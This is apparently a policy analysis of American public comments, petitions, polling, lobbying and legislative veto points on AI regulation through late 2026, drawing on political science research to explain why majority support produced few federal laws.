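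Carvão and colleagues singled out 463 responses that expressed a strong message without detailed recommendations. Most described AI as theft of creative work. Many also mentioned job losses, environmental damage or national security, and they called for stronger legal protection, stricter rules or even a halt to AI development. Carvão and colleagues found that the large technology companies generally lacked interest in safety, with Anthropic a notable exception. It wanted the government to require developers to test for national security risks if evidence showed that such risks were critical.

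They also wrongly called the responses a representative snapshot of American opinion. Respondents chose to take part, and people whose livelihoods were at stake had the most reason to write. In polls with random or balanced samples, people report worries about jobs, scams, children and loss of control. A reader could not have guessed any of these from the individual comments, 95% of which were about copyright.

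### Whether the plan reflected the comments

The finished plan, published in July 2025, gave organizations some of what they wanted and individuals very little. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with the 755 responses that did not come from individuals. The plan included their frequent requests for AI education, more data centers and electricity, and cooperation between government and business. It left out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, which were also common requests. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded had raised copyright.

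Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, reached a similar conclusion using topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often appear together. The plan's topics mostly matched those raised by the private sector, while individuals' concerns about AI's effects on life were less prominent.

Companies' comments may not have influenced the plan, even where the plan matches them. In January, before anyone could comment, Trump had ordered his administration to remove barriers to American AI leadership, so he and the industry may have agreed from the start. Researchers can't compare the plan with an earlier draft because the White House didn't publish one. There is stronger evidence that individuals' comments on copyright had no visible effect, since thousands of people made the same complaint and the plan never mentions copyright.

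The White House also had no legal duty to answer the comments, because it had collected them through a request for information rather than a proposed rule. When a federal agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, accept comments and respond to the significant ones.

Even in formal rulemaking, large numbers of similar comments have limited influence. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla and colleagues (2020) studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns, in which organizations get supporters to submit identical or nearly identical comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. They found that the agency was less responsive to these campaigns than to detailed technical comments. An agency may have to defend its rule in court with evidence, and more copies of the same letter don't provide any.

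Smaller AI consultations also had little visible effect. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three, which drew 326 responses in the United States, 510 in Australia and 73 in Colombia. The American consultation asked whether developers should be able to release their most capable models for anyone to download, and individuals sent 74% of the comments. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments had publicized its request widely or appeared responsive to the answers. Their evidence on influence is weaker than their evidence on publicity, because officials can use a comment without acknowledging it.

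### A comparison with net neutrality

Ten thousand comments is a lot for AI but not for a technology issue that has caught the public's attention. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million in 2017, when it proposed repealing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that generated millions for repeal, and a college student had submitted millions against repeal under invented names.

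The roughly 4 million remaining comments were about 400 times as many as the White House received on AI. The most comparable AI consultation, the U.S. Copyright Office's 2023 inquiry, did not receive many more than the White House, with 10,371 comments according to IPWatchdog's *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments on AI* (2025). Many of the comments in both of the AI consultations that passed 10,000 came from the dispute over creative work, in which many people have a personal financial stake. Concern about losing control of AI has not yet produced as many comments.

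More comments might not have changed the result. A Stanford study identified about 800,000 comments on the net neutrality repeal that people had written in their own words, and found that more than 99% of them opposed the repeal. The FCC repealed the rules anyway. It had adopted them two years earlier, after receiving about 4 million mostly supportive comments. The public was on the same side both times, but in between, the White House changed hands and Republicans gained control of the commission.

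### Petitions and open letters

Signing a petition takes less effort than calling or submitting a public comment. Signing Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI*, which has a goal of one million signatures, requires only an email address, a name and a country. For most AI petitions, the organizers report the signature counts themselves.

| Petition | Main request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the most powerful AI | More than 30,000 |
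| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 134,015 |
| Care2 petition, 2026 | Binding federal AI safety law | 29,455 |
| Resistbot letter on AI regulation | Binding federal law, including limits on AI that improves itself | 1,394 |
| Resistbot letter on superintelligence, 2026 | Passage of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 1,309 |

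The first two came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Pranksters added false names to the 2023 letter soon after it appeared. The institute now checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review signatures before publishing them, so 134,015 is probably close to the number of real people who signed. Anyone in the world could sign, and the checks don't identify which signers are American voters.

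The three smaller petitions address Congress directly. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent* names senators who could advance a bill. Resistbot, which lets people write to officials by text message, combines a petition with a letter. Its *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gained 1,235 signers in a single week, and its *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It’s Too Late* drew a similar number.

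Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 petition for a global slowdown in AI, could become much larger. YouTube creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers are promoting it, and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The subscriber total is only the potential audience, and it counts people who follow several of the creators more than once. The petition asks for a ZIP code so that the organizers can send each signature to the signer's representative, which makes the signatures more useful to a congressional office than a worldwide total.

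Scripps News made a still larger claim in its 2026 headline *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*. No AI petition with a published count comes near a million signatures, so the "millions" may include members of organizations that endorsed a demand. Both organizations and individuals have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, released in March 2026. Members of a church or union that endorsed a declaration may never have heard of it.

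Letters by experts and employees show concern among people who work on AI. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, mattered because leading researchers and company heads signed it. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the U.S. government to help develop ways to slow AI development. A copy of the list of signers saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher total the next day. Of the 1,134, 267 had signed anonymously, which suggests that some thought signing could hurt their careers. Signing despite that risk shows more about the strength of a person's concern than entering an email address into a web form, but these workers are not a sample of the public.

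Petitions rarely force an official to do anything. The British Parliament considers a petition on its website for debate once 100,000 British residents or citizens have signed it, and the US Congress has no similar rule. A debate doesn't have to change policy, and in 2019 the British government refused a petition to cancel the country's departure from the European Union that more than 6 million people had signed. For campaign groups, the more practical benefit of a petition may be a list of people they can later ask to call a legislator.

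### Stated willingness and reported action

No published survey appears to have asked the same people whether they would contact an official or sign a petition about AI and whether they already had. Both answers are needed to measure the gap between what people say they would do and what they do. Polls mostly ask which policy people support, which requires even less of them than a promise to act.

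Surveys on climate change suggest how wide the gap between willingness to act and action on AI could be. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication has regularly asked Americans whether they would join a campaign to persuade elected officials to act on global warming. Roughly three in ten have said they definitely or probably would, while only 1% or 2% have said they were already taking part. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because people tend to overstate how politically active they are.

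Even among people interested enough to join ControlAI's mailing list about extinction risk from AI, most had probably not used the group's tools to contact a lawmaker. The 30,000 people who wrote to lawmakers equal about 15% of the list's 200,000 subscribers. This comparison is rough because the list was still growing after the count of writers ended, and some of the writers may never have subscribed.

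The gap is far wider for the general public. Team Human cites a September 2026 poll in which 68% of voters supported a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. If the same share of all American adults agreed, that would be about 180 million people. Even if all 30,000 of ControlAI's writers had been American, they would be one in 6,000 of those people. The true share is higher because other groups also organize calls and letters, and some people write on their own, but it would still be under 1% if 50 times as many people had taken part.

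Weak concern about AI is one explanation. About a quarter of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2018 that they had contacted an elected official in the past year. Tens of millions of people therefore contact officials, but mostly about other issues, which fits AI's low rank when people have to choose among issues.

Another explanation is that few people have been asked to act. In *Voice and Equality* (1995), a large study of American political participation, Verba, Schlozman and Brady concluded that people stay out of politics because they can't take part, don't want to, or haven't been asked. Most Americans had probably never heard of the moratorium on state AI laws while the Senate was debating it. One Resistbot letter gained nearly all its signers in a single week, which looks more like the result of promotion than of a sudden change in public concern.

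Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving survey respondents a chance to contact their representative. After asking about AI, they would show a random half of the respondents a link that sends a message about AI, and show the other half a similar link about a more familiar issue, such as health care costs. If people used both links at about the same rate, the low number of messages about AI would mostly be due to few people having been asked to write. If far fewer used the AI link, weak concern would be the better explanation.

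## Why majority support for regulation has had limited effect on policy

Polls have found majorities for regulating AI since 2023, but by early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. States did pass safety laws, however, and the Senate refused to block them. An explanation of why majority support has had limited effect has to account for these decisions as well as those that went against the majority.

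### The record on AI legislation

| Date | Decision | Compared with majority opinion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Probably against |
| July 2025 | The Senate removes a moratorium on state AI laws, 99 to 1 | With |
| September and December 2025 | California enacts SB 53 and New York enacts the RAISE Act | With, but weaker than SB 1047 |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders action against state AI laws | Against |
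| June 2026 | The federal government restricts releases of new AI models | With, but without visible pressure from voters |
| December 2026 | Three major AI safety bills are pending in Congress | Undecided |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could also be dangerous. Whether the veto went against public opinion depends on the poll. Surveys conducted for the bill's supporters found large majorities in favor. A survey for the California Chamber of Commerce, in which voters were told that startups could face fines for disobeying state bureaucrats, found more opposition than support.

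In May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Schneier on Security describes Congress as essentially unanimous in defeating it, which overlooks the House vote. Senate opposition was also weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests, since Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and he could no longer win.

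In December 2025, after Congress had refused to override state AI laws, Trump tried to limit them by executive order. The order relies on lawsuits and withheld funds. It can't repeal state laws, which stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

Thirty-eight states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. The two best-known safety laws, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require less of companies than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish safety plans and report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislative leaders agreed to weaken it, including by cutting the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

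Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills by October 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026). Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bills then became stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three major proposals pending on December 4.

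| Bill | What it would add | Backers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, binding safety standards, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Two House Democrats and one House Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

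All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored that version, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new version is closer to public opinion on state laws, but Obernolte, who was the bill's lead Republican, has not formally joined it.

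### A few companies against a large public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often organize better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a testing rule would cost each of five AI companies $100 million and be worth $5 to each of 260 million adults. The public would gain $1.3 billion and the companies would lose $500 million. But each company would willingly spend $1 million to stop the rule, while few people would give up an afternoon for $5, especially since they would benefit whether or not they helped pass it.

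The political scientist James Q. Wilson developed this idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He argued that a law that would impose costs on a few and give small benefits to many usually needs an entrepreneur, someone such as a legislator or activist who builds support for it on the public's behalf, often after a scandal or disaster. Scott Wiener and Alex Bores did this for AI safety. Wilson's argument also helps explain why other AI disputes drew more participation. People living next to a planned data center and artists whose work companies use for training each have a lot to lose, and these groups filed the petitions and sent the comments.

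The argument fits AI less well in two respects. AI companies don't all oppose regulation, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The public also has organized allies. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and for states to keep the right to go further. Donors can fund this work, so it doesn't depend on millions of people volunteering their time.

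AI companies' spending on federal lobbying has grown quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). The table combines POGO's figures with those in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. The 2025 amounts are estimates based on the growth rates in the two sources.

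| Companies | Period | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to June | Just over $1.1 million | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | About $1.2 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | July to September | About $4.7 million | About $7.5 million |

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in earlier years. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put the first-quarter total for 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

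These totals show how much access companies can buy, but not what they asked for. Lobbying reports don't give a company's position on each bill or how much it spent on each, and these companies also lobby on subjects such as chip exports and antitrust. Pro-regulation super PACs outspent their opponents in the midterms, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that more than $180 million in political donations from the industry drowns out the public, but it counts Anthropic among the donors.

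The timing of companies' lobbying also makes it hard to conclude that it prevented regulation. Companies spent the most just as the public turned against data centers and Congress began to consider stronger bills, so they were probably reacting to the threat of regulation. Bills got stronger despite their spending.

### Quiet decisions and public fights

Companies may have more influence over an issue when few voters pay attention to it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters ignored the subject, because politicians relied on the managers' expertise and settled the details in informal committees. Once an issue became prominent, politicians had to worry about voters, and managers lost much of their advantage.

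Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws put it in a budget bill of about 1,000 pages, which the House passed with little debate. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had. Over the next few weeks, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors publicly objected to the moratorium, and support for it in the Senate collapsed.

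But the attention to the moratorium came mostly from officials who stood to lose power, not from voters, so its defeat is good evidence that publicity can hurt an industry's proposal but weaker evidence that senators feared the public. Publicity also doesn't guarantee that regulation will pass. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though it drew national news coverage.

Lax and Phillips's study of 39 state policies also found that the factors that most increased the chance of policy matching the majority's view were the prominence of the issue, term limits for legislators, and a professional legislature, meaning one with well-paid members, long sessions and large staffs. Interest groups had more effect on whether policy was too liberal or too conservative than on how often it differed from the majority's position. California and New York have two of the country's most professional legislatures, and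 both passed AI safety laws. But Democrats controlled both legislatures, so party, rather than professionalism, could explain the laws.

Data centers are the most prominent AI issue, and voters got the outcome they wanted in 40 of 41 local measures on them. Because voters decided those measures directly, the results don't show how legislators respond to such a prominent issue.

### Whether average citizens influence policy at all

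A more pessimistic view is that public opinion hardly affects policy on any issue. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) checked whether the policy changes proposed in 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 happened within four years. They estimated the separate influence of people in the middle of the income range, people at the 90th percentile, and interest groups. The coefficient for middle-income people was 0.03, close to no influence, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups.

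Bashir (2015) showed that this method can easily miss real influence, because average and affluent people mostly want the same things. The correlation between their preferences was 0.78 even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir generated artificial data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In more than 20% of trials, the method still estimated their coefficient as essentially zero.

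The political scientist Peter Enns found a different problem in Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at policies on which income groups disagreed. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, Enns argues that this choice created Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the full data disappears or reverses in part of it. A reader of the blog illustrates this with an example in which policymakers give poor and rich people equal weight.

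| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four policies, those with more support among the poor are more likely to become law. But a researcher who looked only at B and C, the two policies on which the groups disagree, would see a 50% chance of passage whether 30% or 70% of the poor were in favor, and would conclude that the poor had no influence. The researcher would reach the same conclusion about the rich.

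Gelman questioned how much Enns's analysis changes, since it still found that policies were more likely to become law when the affluent liked them more than other groups did. Enns replied that this isn't clearly an advantage for the affluent, because those policies include some that most affluent people opposed. He also noted that someone at the 90th percentile of income is not one of the super-rich, whose views these surveys can't measure.

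The dispute matters less for AI than for taxes or welfare, because too few people oppose AI regulation for that to be the majority view among the affluent. In the AI Policy Institute's January survey, 8% of likely voters wanted no regulation. Even if all of them were in the richest fifth of voters, they would make up only 40% of that fifth. This reasoning doesn't apply to the people who gave Leading the Future tens of millions of dollars, and surveys of the affluent provide no information about them.

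By Bashir's figures, changes favored by at least 80% of middle-income Americans happened within four years 47% of the time, compared with 52% for changes favored by at least 80% of affluent Americans. So even very popular proposals have had about an even chance of success, whichever group supports them. The first polls to find large majorities for AI regulation won't be four years old until 2027. By that standard, the lack of a federal law in 2026 is not unusual and may need no explanation specific to AI.

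### How a small minority can outweigh a large majority

*The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) opens with a well-known case of majority opinion failing to change policy. After a gunman killed 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, polls found that 90% of Americans supported expanding background checks on gun buyers, but the Senate failed to pass a measure to do so. President Obama attributed this to the other 10% staying focused on the issue at election time. Senate rules also mattered, because 54 senators voted for the measure and it needed 60.

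List and Sturm (2006), in *How Elections Matter*, built a mathematical model of this kind of influence. In the model, a politician decides on a main issue, such as public spending, and a secondary one, such as environmental policy. Most voters choose by the main issue and are indifferent to the other. Two small groups vote only on the secondary issue, one for the policy and one against it. They can't observe the politician's private views, so they judge by what the politician does in the first term. When supporters of the policy outnumber opponents, a politician who privately dislikes it will still adopt it if:

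Increase in the chance of re-election × value of another term > personal cost of adopting the policy

The chance of re-election rises more when one single-issue group is much larger than the other and when the election is close. The indifferent majority does not affect the decision, whatever its members tell pollsters. In a final term, re-election is impossible, so politicians do what they personally prefer.

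List and Sturm tested this on American governors, many of whom face term limits. Once governors could not run again, they adopted less environmentally friendly policies in states with large environmental groups and greener policies in states with small ones. Governors with overwhelming support were much less likely to adjust their policies to elections. Lobbying alone would not easily explain why policy changed when a governor reached a term limit.

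Bouton and colleagues found similar behavior among U.S. senators, who serve six-year terms. Democratic senators in the last two years of a term were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights than Democrats further from re-election. When Bouton and colleagues compared each senator with their own earlier votes, the difference was about 10 points. Republicans became about 1 to 2 points more favorable to environmental rules near elections. Neither change appeared among senators who were retiring or held safe seats. Senators did not change their votes on abortion, which has committed single-issue voters on both sides.

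This could also explain why Matsusaka found that legislators from competitive seats were no more likely than others to vote in line with majority opinion. A close race gives a legislator a reason to please voters who might switch, and most voters in the majority won't switch.

### The vote count for a legislator who supports AI regulation

Suppose a legislator represents 100,000 voters, of whom 80% favor an AI safety bill, 10% oppose it and 10% have no opinion. If the legislator supports the bill, 1% of those in favor (800 voters) switch from the opponent to the legislator, and 10% of those against it (1,000 voters) switch the other way. A super PAC then runs hostile ads, which persuade another 0.5% of all voters (500) to leave. The legislator ends up with 700 fewer votes after supporting a bill that most voters favor. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes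 punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules as one aim of such groups.

| Group | Voters | Share who switch | Votes gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favor of the bill | 80,000 | 1% | +800 |
| Opposed to the bill | 10,000 | 10% | −1,000 |
| No opinion | 10,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Persuaded by hostile ads | 100,000 | 0.5% | −500 |
| Total | | | −700 |

Even without the ads, the legislator loses 200 votes by siding with 80% of the public. With the ads, the legislator loses 700 votes and the opponent gains them, so the margin shifts by 1.4 percentage points. To break even, the legislator would need almost 1.9% of regulation's supporters to switch instead of 1%. The ads can have this effect without mentioning AI, and most real ones didn't mention it.

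A legislator would lose votes by supporting an AI regulation bill only if opponents were far more willing than supporters to switch their vote over it, and there is little evidence that they are. In the AI Policy Institute's January survey, 81% wanted guardrails and 8% wanted no regulation. If 1% of each group would switch, supporting the bill would gain 810 votes and lose 80 for every 100,000 voters. Opponents would have to be about ten times as willing to switch as supporters before the legislator lost votes.

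The voters with the strongest feelings about AI seem to want more restrictions. Residents petitioned for most of the local data center measures, and red-state voters of both parties reacted badly to Republican candidates who backed preemption. No comparable group of ordinary voters campaigned for light regulation. The committed opponents of AI regulation are mostly companies and investors, who have money but few votes, whereas the committed minority in gun politics consists of millions of gun owners.

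For AI, then, fear of hostile spending is a better explanation than fear of losing single-issue voters. But a loss of 0.5% of voters is a high estimate for a general election, where campaign contact rarely persuades many people. In the equal-switching case, the ads would have to lose the legislator more than 730 votes to make supporting the bill a mistake. Legislators could still overestimate the danger, or worry mainly about a primary, where ads have more influence.

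The few existing cases fit the re-election model only loosely. The one senator who voted to keep the moratorium on state laws, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, had announced two days earlier that he would not run again. His vote fits the model if he privately favored the moratorium. But Newsom was in his final term both when he vetoed SB 1047 and when he signed SB 53, so a term limit can't explain why he treated the bills differently.

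If the new Senate holds several votes on AI, researchers could repeat Bouton and colleagues' comparison. Senators who face re-election in 2028 should support regulation more than senators in the same party who face it in 2030 or 2032. If they don't, fear of voters probably isn't affecting their decisions much.

### Bills that never reach a vote

Voters can only punish legislators for positions they can see, and most members of Congress have never had to vote on AI safety. Party leaders and committee chairs decide which bills get a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that three senators each had an AI bill that month and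 none had a timetable. Without a recorded vote, members can put their names on a popular bill and tell voters about it while avoiding a choice between voters and donors.

Political leaders had different reasons for not acting. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-regulate" and warned that a moratorium on AI development would end the United States' lead over China. Trump had called the issue a "hoax." John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote and pointed to other priorities. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for AI, was unsure of reaching a bipartisan deal. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

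Each of these people held a veto point, a stage at which one person or group can stop a bill. A federal bill has to get through committees, the House floor, a Senate that usually requires 60 votes, agreement between the two chambers, and the president. If popular bills had an independent 70% chance of clearing each of these five stages, only about 17% would become law.

Veto points explain the record on AI policy better than most other theories because they also account for the majority's wins. Preemption of state AI laws had to pass through the same stages as a new federal regulation bill, and Congress rejected it in July 2025 and again that December, when negotiators left it out of the annual defense bill. The public therefore got its way on keeping state laws but not on passing a new federal one. A system that makes any change difficult would produce both results, with or without pressure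 from voters.

Vague public preferences make it easier for leaders to wait. Someone who wants guardrails might be satisfied by any of the three bills pending in December, although one would require government approval before a release and another would set no binding standards. A legislator who votes against MONITOR can support FRONTIER and truthfully claim to favor regulation. The conflicting polls on SB 1047 suggest that opponents can also weaken support for a specific bill by describing it differently.

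Politicians' misperception of public opinion is a weaker explanation for inaction in 2026 than it might have been earlier. Congressional aides and state politicians have misjudged opinion on other issues, but by September Trump's pollster was warning Republicans about data centers. Leaders who still opposed federal rules had probably heard that the public disagreed. They could have reasoned that they would lose few votes over AI, since most voters ranked other issues higher.

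### Pressure from outside the electorate

The strongest federal restrictions on AI so far have come from the executive branch. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. An executive order that month also called for companies to voluntarily give the government early access to new models. OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

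These actions moved policy toward the greater oversight most voters wanted, but there is little sign that voters caused them. The administration relied on a national security power, acted without a vote in Congress, and was not responding to any campaign for such a measure. Three months later, Trump was still dismissing the need for guardrails, writing that the country already had "tremendous" power over AI companies. Officials seem to have imposed the June restrictions for reasons other than public opinion.

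Companies' softer position on regulation is also hard to attribute to the election. The day after the midterms, Hashim predicted that AI companies would tone down their opposition to avoid upsetting the new Congress and to prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2029, but he said this trend had already begun. In September, Roll Call reported dire warnings from the industry about the national security risks of advanced AI. By early December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were calling for standards to keep people in control of the future, according to Hashim and colleagues. This was a notable change in tone for Brockman, who had been one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. A better test will be whether OpenAI supports a bill that would let the government block its models.

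### Prospects after the midterms

The midterms changed who controls the agenda, so they could change AI policy even if most people who backed Democrats did so because of other issues, such as grocery prices. From January, Johnson and Barrasso will no longer be able to stop an AI bill from reaching the floor, and Cruz will no longer chair his committee.

Hashim predicted that a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, with tough safety standards and mandatory testing, would pass in the first few months of 2027. He argued that Republicans would be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat and that members would be less afraid of Leading the Future. When he wrote, Democrats seemed likely to hold 56 Senate seats and to need only four Republicans to end debate. They ended up with closer to 54, so they would need six. In early December, the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer,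 and none of the three bills had a Republican backer in the Senate.

The other obstacle is that Trump would have to sign a bill. Hashim guessed that he might sign one he would have rejected a year earlier, because he hates losing and might replace the advisers who led the party to defeat. Trump's administration has continued to impose its own requirements, and a White House body called the SI Force gave developers of the most advanced AI until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Trump may prefer powers he can use or drop at will to a law that binds him as well as the companies.

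Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 54 senators and 259 representatives, Democrats would need 13 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Republicans are more likely to vote with them on a bill about children's safety or testing for weapons risks than on one that limits the pace of AI development.

State governments may act sooner. Hashim expects the new Democratic governors of Georgia and Texas to restrict data centers further, and he cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the country's planned growth in data center capacity. These measures would follow public opinion on data centers without regulating what AI systems do.

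The three safety bills in Congress will expire when the current session ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed in early 2027, most of its requirements would not take effect until 18 months later, in the second half of 2028.
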